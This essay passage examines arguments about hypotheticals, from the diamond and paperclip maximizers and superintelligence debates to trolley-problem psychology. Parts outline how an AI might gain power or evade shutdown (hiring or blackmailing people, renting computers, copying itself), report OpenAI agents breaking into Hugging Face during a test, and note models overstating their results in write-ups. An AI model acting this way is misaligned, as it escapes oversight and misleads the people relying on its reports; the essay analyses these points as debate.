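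Turner said openly that he was changing the problem and why, which is what TimS had asked of people who fight a hypothetical. But a solution to the new problem would not solve the old one. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the original challenge was to build something that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, and that Turner's method would teach us little about how to do that. Soares also saw no reason why the AI's motivation to make diamond should prevail when it began to reflect on its conflicting motivations. *Shard theory alignment requires magic* (2023) makes a complaint much like the one about ideal goodness, using "magic" for steps that we don't yet know how to carry out.

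Two features of the original problem return in Turner's own account. The first is the problem of connecting a goal to a changing model of the world. Turner leaves open whether an AI's motivation to be near diamonds would survive its discovery that it is a program spread across a server farm rather than a robot in a room. The second is the utility function. At first, one shard might make the AI stop to look at a nearby diamond and so lose the chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. Turner thinks that an AI that noticed such losses would reorganize its motivations into one stable utility function. The AI would probably also value things like power and winning games, so it would not be a pure diamond maximizer. But if it did maximize that function, general results about maximizers would apply to it.

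### Whether human values are still unspecified

The diamond problem sets human values aside because nobody could write them down. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that specifying them had turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers expected. His evidence was that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett proposed that we could soon ask a model how good an outcome is and treat its answers as a human value function. He granted that getting an AI to care about that function was a separate problem, which GPT-4 had not solved.

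Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares described a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room because the order left out most of what Mickey cares about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail so badly at such a task.

Much of the argument that followed was about what MIRI's researchers had originally claimed. Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately. Barnett had already said he wasn't accusing anyone of that. The two sides also disagreed about how well a value function must hold up when a superintelligence optimizes it. Soares held that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough to identify what a superintelligence should optimize.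 A function could agree with us about every outcome we have thought of and still give its highest score to a terrible outcome we haven't considered.

Barnett had at least made progress on the undefined term, "what people value". It used to be about as usable as "ideal goodness", but a program can now judge any outcome that someone describes to it. It is less clear that these judgments fit a single utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate quantities such as how much a person would pay for various items. If she would pay $10 for one item and $6 for another, she should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $4. The models' estimates broke rules like this one so often that no single utility function could represent them faithfully. People's own answers are often inconsistent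 too, and prices are not moral judgments. But anyone who wants to give these judgments to a maximizer needs a single scale for it to maximize.

### Whether language models have utility functions

In the weakest sense, an AI has a utility function if its own choices fit one. For a finite set of outcomes, this means that it can rank any two of them and that its preferences never run in a circle. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

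Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model described by this formula almost always picks an outcome whose average is much higher, and wavers between outcomes whose averages are close.

The formula fitted larger models better, and the largest ones had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as it would be for an expected-utility maximizer. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

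But a function that fits one set of choices may not fit another. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of these outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from weakest to strongest. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A model with consistent preferences should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. On average, only 59.5 percent of the seven-step sequences met this condition, although the models ordered the versions correctly 97.3 percent of the time when comparing them directly.

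The test is strict in that a single dip fails the whole sequence, even though most sequences did rise overall. It is also lenient in that a flat sequence passes, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, produced unusually flat ones. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than its smaller Mini version. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points but lowered the score of the open-weight model GLM-4.5 by about 9.

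A consistent ranking may also have no effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports that rankings fitted to some of seven models' choices predicted about 94 percent of the rest. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Other language models compared the results without knowing what had been promised. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance.

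The models could do better work, since a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of its comparisons. The sponsor also affected their work, which got worse when the money would go to something harmful. So Zhou and Ackerman's models had utility functions in the weak sense, but those functions did not direct their effort the way a maximizer's would.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers a model's preferences from actions whose results are uncertain. These inferred preferences described the model's later actions much better than its stated preferences did. However, they concern tradeoffs within a particular task rather than a single goal for the whole future.

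### Whether greater capability produces maximizers

Someone who reasons about maximizers can reply that today's models are only a step toward them. Turner's story gives a reason to expect this, since an agent with conflicting motivations does worse by its own standards, and a more capable one would notice. Mazeika and colleagues found a trend with model size that also supports this reply, though the test by Ajayi and colleagues did not reproduce it.

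Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, predicted nearly the opposite. They divided a model's errors into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would err mainly through bias. In tests of science questions, coding and safety, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. They tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this result was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

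A LessWrong user objected in RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that this measure is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. He has a point, since a chess player who loses every game through a different blunder still wants to win them all. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* (2026) adds that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues concede that if the training objective itself is wrong, bias could come to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink. A capable system would then consistently pursue the wrong goal.

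They also argue that exact optimizers make up a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems. That is weak evidence, because training doesn't choose systems at random. One commenter on RobertM's post thought that the AI industry is explicitly trying to build systems with long-term coherence, regardless of what would happen by default. Another pointed out that capability can grow while coherence falls, since Google is more capable but less coherent than it was with fewer than ten employees.

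On this evidence, it would be a mistake to treat current language models as maximizers of one fixed function, and anyone who bases a policy argument on that premise needs to defend it. We can infer less about future systems that companies train to pursue one objective over long periods. The evidence also doesn't affect the question of principle, because a program that really did maximize diamond would face the problems Yudkowsky listed whether or not training ever produces one.

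### Paperclips

The diamond maximizer resembles a more famous case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In that case, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. People often answer that a superintelligence would not be so stupid, but this rejects the case's assumption that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Under that assumption, a mind's skill at achieving goals does not determine which goals it has.

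The denial is an argument if it comes with a reason. Someone might hold that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and be moved by them, or that language models pick up human concerns as they become capable by learning from human writing, so a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips is unlikely. The second reason is a realizability objection, and a reasonable one against a prediction that such a machine is coming. It needs evidence that models acquire the concerns as well as the knowledge. Although GPT-4 impressed Barnett, he did not claim that it cared about human values.

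The answer is an evasion if "stupid" only means that paperclips aren't worth wanting. The AI could know that we think this and have no reason to act on it. In an essay that Barnett quotes, Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that if an AI were to discard its first values once it was clever enough to understand better ones, a programmer would have to write that instruction too, including what counts as better. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares the AI to people, who have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent.

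## Superhuman ability as a premise

The paperclip story assumes an AI with a strange goal and so much ability that nobody can stop it. Some people reject the second assumption because they doubt that anyone could build a machine far more capable than every person. Others can imagine such a machine but doubt that it would be unstoppable. Critics often raise both doubts at once, though evidence for one may not support the other.

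### Cegłowski's objections and MIRI's answers

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, raised both in a talk in Zagreb, which he published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He was criticizing Bostrom's book of the same name, which argues that an AI might improve itself rapidly until it escaped human control. He conceded at the start that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. He then gave eleven substantive objections, followed by complaints about the culture of people who worry about AI. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answered all of them in January 2017. As recently as June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarized the talk approvingly.

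Cegłowski objected to the premise itself, saying that "general intelligence" has so many meanings that we don't know whether it is a quantity anyone could maximize. If it isn't a quantity, the phrase "sixty thousand times as smart" makes no sense. MIRI replied that the argument doesn't need the phrase. It said that whatever ability lets people but not mice build submarines and particle accelerators must be fairly general, because our ancestors built neither while that ability was evolving.

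Three objections deny that an AI could reach such ability quickly by redesigning itself:

- Nobody can find the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it, and an artificial mind may be just as interconnected. MIRI answered that a program that finds a faster way to do its arithmetic can patch itself and restart.
- Intelligent creatures need long childhoods, and an AI would have to learn from people at human speed. MIRI answered that a machine can learn from many people at once. By its estimate, a year of records from Britain's National Health Service contains about 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. But a doctor also learns by trying a treatment and waiting, which no archive can speed up.
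- The AI successes of 2016 came from pouring data into fairly simple networks, which gave an AI nothing to tweak. MIRI allowed that this might be so, and answered that a danger can deserve early work without being imminent.

Most of the other objections assume a brilliant machine but challenge what Bostrom infers from it. One is that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and Einstein would have had to use force. Another is that the Australian army failed to defeat emus with machine guns in the 1930s. MIRI answered that people are easier to influence through text than cats are, because you can hire them, blackmail them or reason with them. An AI with an internet connection could pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. MIRI's reply is stronger than the objections, but it shows only that an AI would have ways to influence people, not that people would be unable to resist.

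Cegłowski also said that ability belongs to civilizations more than to individuals. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a chip. MIRI replied that a server farm could run villages of Einsteins, who would share every discovery and start from everything humanity knows. These Einsteins would still need somebody's factory to make the chips.

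Cegłowski raised two objections about motives. His brilliant roommate spent his time playing World of Warcraft, and a paperclip AI might spend its time writing poems about paperclips. MIRI answered that an agent that ranks plans by the expected number of paperclips will choose the factory over the poems. That is true of a maximizer, but the evidence on language models doesn't settle whether future systems will be maximizers. MIRI took the roommate to suggest that we might be able to design AI with limited ambitions, though companies may have little financial reason to do so.

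The eleventh objection works against Cegłowski's own conclusion. He said that we can't even build a secure webcam, so we won't manage to program reliable ethics into an AI that keeps rewriting itself. This is a reason to doubt the proposed safeguard, but not the danger it is meant to prevent. MIRI agreed that nobody should attempt to program ethics into such an AI, and preferred AI systems with limited tasks that people can correct.

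The rest of the talk is mostly about the believers. Cegłowski called their view a religion that multiplies enormous stakes by tiny probabilities, and he thought it encouraged megalomania, hero complexes, mass collection of data and the belief that we live in a simulation. All of that could be true of people who were right about AI. MIRI illustrated this with two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that it is 5. Mocking them for being clowns doesn't help us find the mistake. Cegłowski had a stronger argument when he compared AI risk to string theory, since nobody could test claims about AI risk with the technology of the time. MIRI called this "a huge problem". He also compared our understanding of the mind to the alchemists' understanding of matter, and MIRI replied that people may be able to build a powerful problem-solver without understanding consciousness.

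MIRI ended by saying that it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it gave up any one of five beliefs: that an AI's power can grow without its benevolence growing, that more computing ability leads to more power, that AI could improve itself in a loop measured in weeks rather than years, that companies have strong incentives to build maximizers, and that a problem-solver without empathy is easier to build than one with it.

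### Ability and power

The second of those beliefs divides two widely read works of 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and at steering events toward a goal. They exclude tasks that people already do about as well as possible, such as tic-tac-toe. They ask readers to suppose that somebody builds such a mind with methods like today's. They then argue, rather than stipulate, that it would have bad goals and would defeat us.

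Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April of the same year. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take a long time to change how they work. They think the right thing to measure is power, not intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment.

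Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for AI methods improving at any speed, even through AI's own research, although they think the field is nowhere near that. But they refuse to suppose an AI that is more intelligent than people working with AI, or one whose ability alone gives it power. They think many of the limits on an AI come from what people let it do, and that it cannot remove those limits by improving its own design. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

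The charge of incoherence rests on the claim that no single scale can measure intelligence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group that published the forecast *AI 2027*, cites a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a snake can be longer than a man and much thinner. But a jumbo jet is larger than a man by every ordinary measure, so nobody has to decide how much length counts against width. In the same way, an AI that did better than people on every mental task would be more capable however we weighted the tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* accepts that general intelligence doesn't reduce to one number, but still treats it as a real ability to reach many goals in many environments.

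The objection that superhuman ability is impossible depends on how far human performance can be exceeded. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes tasks limited by computation, such as chess, from tasks with intrinsic limits, such as writing, and tasks limited by available knowledge, such as medical research. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to treat human performance as the limit. It notes that people in 1980 would have thought no one could forecast better than professional pundits, but trained amateurs have since done so.

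*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that comparing AI with people using AI makes the claim true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people. Around 2013, human partners stopped adding anything to the best chess programs, yet a person who copies a program's moves still plays as well as the program. This is a good objection to the general claim, but it doesn't affect the two predictions. Those could turn out to be false, because they compare AI with trained people who have only simple automated tools.

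### When the definition contains the conclusion

The people who worry about superintelligence can make a similar mistake. Suppose someone argues as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI can overcome any obstacle to its goals.
2. Human resistance would be an obstacle to its goals.
3. So a superintelligent AI could overcome human resistance.

The argument is valid, but it shows only how the speaker uses the word "superintelligent". The speaker has stipulated that the AI would win, when the question was whether its abilities would be enough to win. A critic can fairly refuse the first premise without denying that AI might one day surpass people at everything.

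Few people state the definition this directly. *The Power of Intelligence* observes that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes coming close to this position when someone asked him to define intelligence. He answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, but realized that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He could have defined it as skill with abstract ideas instead, but physicists have that skill and don't run the world. Patel thinks power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate.

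Yudkowsky and Soares's definition avoids the problem, because a mind can be better than any human at nearly everything and still fail at something. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski gives the example of a 2048-bit encryption key, which all the computing power in the universe could not crack by trying every possibility. The argument goes wrong if a speaker uses the modest definition to show that superintelligence is possible and the unlimited one to show that it would win.

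The speaker can repair the argument by naming the abilities. Cegłowski quotes Bostrom's list of six that an AI would need to take over the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. We might suppose an AI that finds flaws in common software faster than anyone can fix them, earns enough to rent computers, and can run ten thousand copies of itself. Whether its developer could still shut it down then depends on facts, such as whether the companies that rent out computers would notice and cooperate. Part of the supposition is already familiar, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, as the evaluator METR reported that August.

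The critic also has to be more specific in answering the repaired version. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be unusually good at persuading people to act against their own interests, but MIRI's example of hiring someone online doesn't require that, because the person hired wants the money. The AI does need an account and funds, and Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people should control both. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could help its developer get around such limits, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The two sides then disagree about how well institutions would hold up, which is a question evidence can inform.

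### Poe and the chess machine

People who refuse a premise about machines also take a risk. In April 1836, according to the Edgar Allan Poe Society of Baltimore's *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, the *Southern Literary Messenger* published Poe's essay on the Turk, an automaton that toured America playing chess against the public. Poe, in *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, set out to show that it could not be a pure machine. His reasoning went roughly like this:

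1. A machine can carry out a process only if each step follows necessarily from the one before, as in arithmetic.
2. In chess no move follows necessarily from the last, because the players use their judgment.
3. So no machine can play chess by itself, and a mind must be controlling the Turk.

A man was indeed hiding in the cabinet. In *E. A. Poe and the Turk*, a history on Chess.com, batgirl credits Poe with getting most things right except how the man controlled the figure. But the second step doesn't support the third. The rules of chess allow White twenty opening moves, and a machine can have its own rule for choosing one. Shannon's program had such a rule for every position, so the position determined its move just as the figures in an addition determine the sum. Poe also thought that the opponent's free choices would disrupt a machine, but it can wait for each reply and treat the new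 position as new data.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path* recounts Poe's second argument, that a pure machine would win every time. This resembles the inflated definition of superintelligence because it assumes that any machine able to play chess would play it perfectly. Chess programs actually played badly for years before they played well.

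Poe said in 1836 that it could be proved mathematically that no machine could play chess, which would rule out any later invention. He would have been right if he had said only that no mechanism known at the time could do it. The chess master David Levy was more careful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recalls that in 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he said he would stake his life on Kasparov beating Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later.

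### A premise that came true in eight months

Some premises about AI now stop being hypothetical much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which the player has to discover the rules of small interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. A model that could solve most of them was still hypothetical. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Even the lower score would have sounded fanciful in the spring, though the gap between the two shows how much depended on the software around the model.

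AI has done some work that no person had managed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, a central conjecture in discrete geometry that Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

AI models have done worse at other kinds of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task. The task tests something close to the ability to improve how AI learns, which Cegłowski doubted AI would have and MIRI expected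 it to have.

In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the tasks in the same month that it got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against concluding too much from either kind of result, since a very capable system may fail at something that looks easy, and one excellent score doesn't prove broad ability.

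Anyone who says that superhuman AI is not achievable should give a date and a reason. "No model available in November 2026 can do Epoch AI's research to its standard" is a good objection to a plan that needs such a model that month, but it doesn't answer a question of principle. A safety researcher who commented on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* agreed that superintelligence would not arrive within five years, but strongly denied that this was a reason to stop discussing it.

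The critic's reason determines what evidence should change their mind. If the reason is that models can't learn unfamiliar rules, the ARC-AGI-3 scores are strong evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is that institutions limit what AI can do however capable it becomes, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind much. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

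## Syllogism and trolley experiments: whether people accept what they are told

Unlike the critics of superintelligence, who knew which premises they were rejecting, people in psychology experiments often reject a premise without saying so, and probably without noticing. Their own beliefs influence their answers even though the scenario rules those beliefs out. This is called intrusion, and it can change an answer as much as an open refusal does, but is much harder to detect.

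### White bears and rice farmers

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, while the government was collectivizing farms and opening schools. He told them that in the Far North, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked what color the bears there are. One illiterate man replied that he had only seen a black bear, and that each place has its own animals. When asked what Luria's statements implied, the man said that only somebody who had been there could answer.

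The villagers could draw inferences. They generally did better when the premises were about things they knew, such as growing cotton, though they tended to justify their answers from their own experience instead of from what Luria had told them. People with even a little schooling usually answered the question about the bears at once. Luria concluded that schooling and collective work had changed how people think.

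The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner, who worked in Liberia in the 1970s, came to a narrower conclusion. She described a Kpelle farmer who was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr. Smith is not a rice farmer. Asked whether Mr. Smith was a Kpelle man, the farmer said he could answer if he knew Mr. Smith, but he had never met him. He was reasoning from a condition he had supplied himself. Scribner found that when unschooled villagers used the stated premises, their answers were nearly always right. Their mistakes came from dropping premises or adding new ones.

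Scribner suggested that a syllogism is a genre of talk, like a riddle. The listener has to know to reason only from what the speaker says. Most people learn this at school, where teachers constantly ask about trains and apples that nobody can check. Outside school, the farmer's rule of vouching only for what he has seen is often better. A villager who broke it when talking to a stranger from Moscow during collectivization might have regretted it.

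Maria Dias and Paul Harris showed in 1988 that young children can reason from a premise they know is false if somebody signals that they should. They gave children aged about four to six premises such as "All cats bark" and "Rex is a cat", and asked whether Rex barks. When the experimenter simply stated the premises, many children said no, because cats meow. When the experimenter presented them as make-believe, for example as a story about another planet, many more said yes and gave the premise as their reason. In 2005 Dias, Harris and Antonio Roazzi reported that mentioning a distant planet also helped unschooled adults in Brazil reason from the premises they were given.

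Accepting a premise for the sake of argument seems to be a practice. The ability appears early, schooling makes it a habit, and the wording of a question can encourage or suppress it. People who have the habit can still lapse. In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) describe a 1956 finding called "failure to accept the task", in which people judging a syllogism considered whether its conclusion was believable instead of whether it followed from the premises. They suspected that something similar happens when psychologists ask people about runaway trolleys.

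### The switch and the footbridge

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the trolley cases in the 1960s and 1970s. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. Most people approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

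Psychologists have usually interpreted these answers to mean that people who would push are counting lives, which is consequentialist reasoning, and that people who would not are following a rule against killing, which is deontological. This interpretation assumes that both groups accepted the scenario as described.

*Pretensive Shared Reality* treats the footbridge case as a pretend world in which people must take the deaths of nameless, invented workers seriously and also believe that one large man can stop a trolley. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) gave the man a heavy backpack to make this easier to believe. They added that the bystander, Joe, is too light to stop the trolley by jumping himself, and that there is no time to take off the backpack. These details create Alexander's least convenient possible world by ruling out each way of avoiding the question.

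Suppose somebody reads all this and still doubts that the trolley would stop. Let p be the probability that pushing the man saves the five. Assume that he is certain to die if pushed, and that otherwise he is certain to live and the five are certain to die. Pushing then leaves 5p people alive on average and doing nothing leaves one, so pushing is better by this count only when p is greater than 0.2. A person who thinks a body has a one in ten chance of stopping a trolley can therefore refuse to push because she expects it to leave fewer people alive, even though her refusal looks like it follows a moral rule.

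She may also think that the five could hear the trolley and jump clear. If each has a probability q of surviving without help, doing nothing leaves 1 + 5q people alive on average, and pushing leaves more alive only if p exceeds 0.2 + q. At q = 0.25, for example, the chance that pushing succeeds must be above 45 percent.

### What people believe after being told

A few people openly refuse to accept a hypothetical. Greene and colleagues recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, told them the dilemmas might be unrealistic, and asked them to suspend disbelief. In the first experiment, 31 of 664 people (about 5 percent) said they could not or would not do so. In a later one, 44 of 410 (about 11 percent) reported either disbelief or confusion. Greene and colleagues excluded them all from the analysis, which is common practice but removes only those who report the problem.

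Greene and colleagues also asked the remaining participants what would probably happen in real life if Joe acted. People who expected a worse result than the story described found his action less acceptable. The researchers called this "unconscious realism", the tendency to replace a dilemma's unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones. They warned that people might have made up their pessimistic forecasts afterward to justify their answers.

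*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 people. Participants who were told explicitly that an action would have a particular result still substituted their own estimates of how likely the result was, and those estimates influenced their moral judgments. This complicates comparisons between dilemmas, because an experimenter may think that two stories differ only in whether the harm is intended, when readers also think that the plan in one of them is less likely to work.

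Shou and Song found a difference of this kind between two stories of their own. In one, you are driving a truck toward a stopped car with five people in it, and can swerve into a bystander. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent man off a cliff. In their first study, 82 percent of people thought killing was morally better in the car story, but only 47 percent thought so in the hostage story. For a second study, with 401 people, they rewrote both stories to state who "will die" and who "will not die". Even then, people's fitted average estimate of the chance that the five would survive if you killed the one was about 74 percent in the car story and 40 percent in the hostage story. People apparently did not trust the gangster to keep his word.

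To test whether people were inventing these doubts to excuse a choice, Shou and Song asked some of them for probabilities before the moral question and gave others a third option in which nobody died. About nine in ten of those offered this option took it, so they had no need to justify killing or refusing to kill. All the groups gave similar estimates. After Shou and Song controlled for the estimates, the difference in choices between the two stories was no longer statistically significant.

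Some of the doubt may come from the word "will". People say "the battery will last two hours" when they mean that they expect it to. Kortenkamp and Moore showed in 2014 that changing "will" to "might" made people less willing to approve of killing, but they did not check whether people took "will" to mean certainty. Shou, Olney and colleagues tested this across 18 dilemmas in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (2020). Only about 14 percent of answers put the chance that killing would save the five at 100 percent, while about 38 percent treated the victim's death as certain.

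In a second study, Shou and colleagues told half of 272 people that outcomes "will" happen and the other half that they had a "100% chance" of happening. The second wording raised approval of killing in every dilemma, from 35.5 to 43 percent in the footbridge case and from 53 to 67 percent in one called "burning". Some of the apparent refusal to accept the stipulated outcomes was therefore miscommunication, because many readers take "will" to mean "probably". The percentage may also have prompted people to think more analytically, so greater belief in the outcomes may not explain the whole increase.

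Readers can disbelieve a story even when its wording is clear. *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (Körner, Joffe and Deutsch, 2019) compared plausible and implausible versions of the same dilemmas, with the same actions and stated consequences. In two experiments with 417 people, more responses to the implausible versions were refusals to break a moral norm. The paper offers two explanations. One is the calculation above, in which readers discount a benefit they don't believe in. The other is reactance, the resistance people feel when somebody tries to force a choice on them. Readers may well feel it when they notice that the author has ruled out every alternative.

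Implausible stories may also fail to hold people's attention. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, cite a finding that the switch case amused about a third of participants and the footbridge case about two thirds. They wrote new dilemmas based on historical events, including a decision in France in 2007 about when doctors may declare a patient dead and take organs. In two studies with 789 people, participants found these dilemmas more realistic and less absurd than the usual cases, and were more engaged by them.

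### Telling doubt from a moral rule

We can use people's estimates to work out how much of the refusal is due to doubt. In the hostage story, Shou and Song's averages imply about 2.1 survivors if you push James and 2.0 if you don't, because people thought the five had a fair chance of surviving anyway. About 40 percent of people given only the two options chose to push. Most of the refusals there could come from people comparing how many would survive, using their own estimates.

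Shou and Song reached a different conclusion. They calculated that almost everyone's estimates favored killing, even among people who refused, and inferred that something besides probability influenced their choices. But the formula they print for the value of refusing subtracts the chance that the five survive anyway instead of adding it. This makes refusing look much worse than their participants thought it was.

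Their inference holds up better in the footbridge case, using the estimates that Shou and colleagues collected later. On average, participants gave the five a 68.5 percent chance of surviving with a push and about a 25 percent chance without one. That implies about 3.6 survivors if you push and 2.1 if you don't, yet only 24 percent chose to push. Some participants may have had much stronger doubts than the average, but a great many would have needed such doubts to account for the other 76 percent. Even when told that everything was 100 percent certain, more than half of the participants in the second study refused to push.

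Greene and colleagues found something similar when they varied how Joe kills the man. Participants were more accepting when he used a switch to open a trapdoor than when he pushed the man with a pole, even after accounting for what they expected to happen in real life. So doubt about the stated outcome explains some refusals, but many remain unexplained.

An experimenter can separate doubt from rule-following by stating the probability as a number, changing it, and seeing whether people's answers change. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond killing one to save five*, keeping the expected number of lives the same. A missile is heading for a house, and Bob can destroy it with a rocket whose explosion will kill people in a field. In one version the missile will certainly hit a house with five people in it, and in another it has a 1 percent chance of hitting 500 people. Someone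 who only counts expected lives should treat the two versions alike, and so should someone who holds that killing is always wrong.

Across three ratios of lives saved to lives lost, 84 percent of people supported firing the rocket when those in the house would otherwise certainly die, but only 40 percent did when those in the house had a 1 percent risk of dying. When Ryazanov and colleagues instead made the harm from acting uncertain, its probability made no clear difference. People judged a 1 percent chance of killing 100 much as they judged the certain death of one.

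Ryazanov and colleagues estimate that people will accept a given harm for about half as much expected good if the good is certain. Doubt therefore matters more than the 0.2 threshold suggests. Someone who thinks the man has a two-in-three chance of stopping the trolley may refuse to push him partly because he might not stop it, even though pushing him would save more lives on average.

The number of lives at stake also mattered. In another of these experiments, 27 percent of people would kill 99 to save 100, 48 percent would kill one to save two, and 80 percent would kill one to save 100. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues think this fits threshold deontology, the view that killing is wrong unless enough is at stake. If they are right, a person who refuses to kill in one case can be following a rule, even if they would agree to kill when the ratio of lives saved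 to lives lost is higher.

People's moral judgments also depend on more than the expected number of deaths. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a man can save two people for certain by raising the risk of death for each of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. Wherever the risk starts, the plan adds one expected death among the bystanders. On a scale from −5 to 5, people rated the plan 1.55 on average when the risk rose from 0 to 25 percent, and −0.55 when it rose from 75 to 100. They seem to have objected to leaving the bystanders no chance of survival. The footbridge case also leaves its victim no chance of survival, so a person who accepts every detail of the scenario might refuse for that reason.

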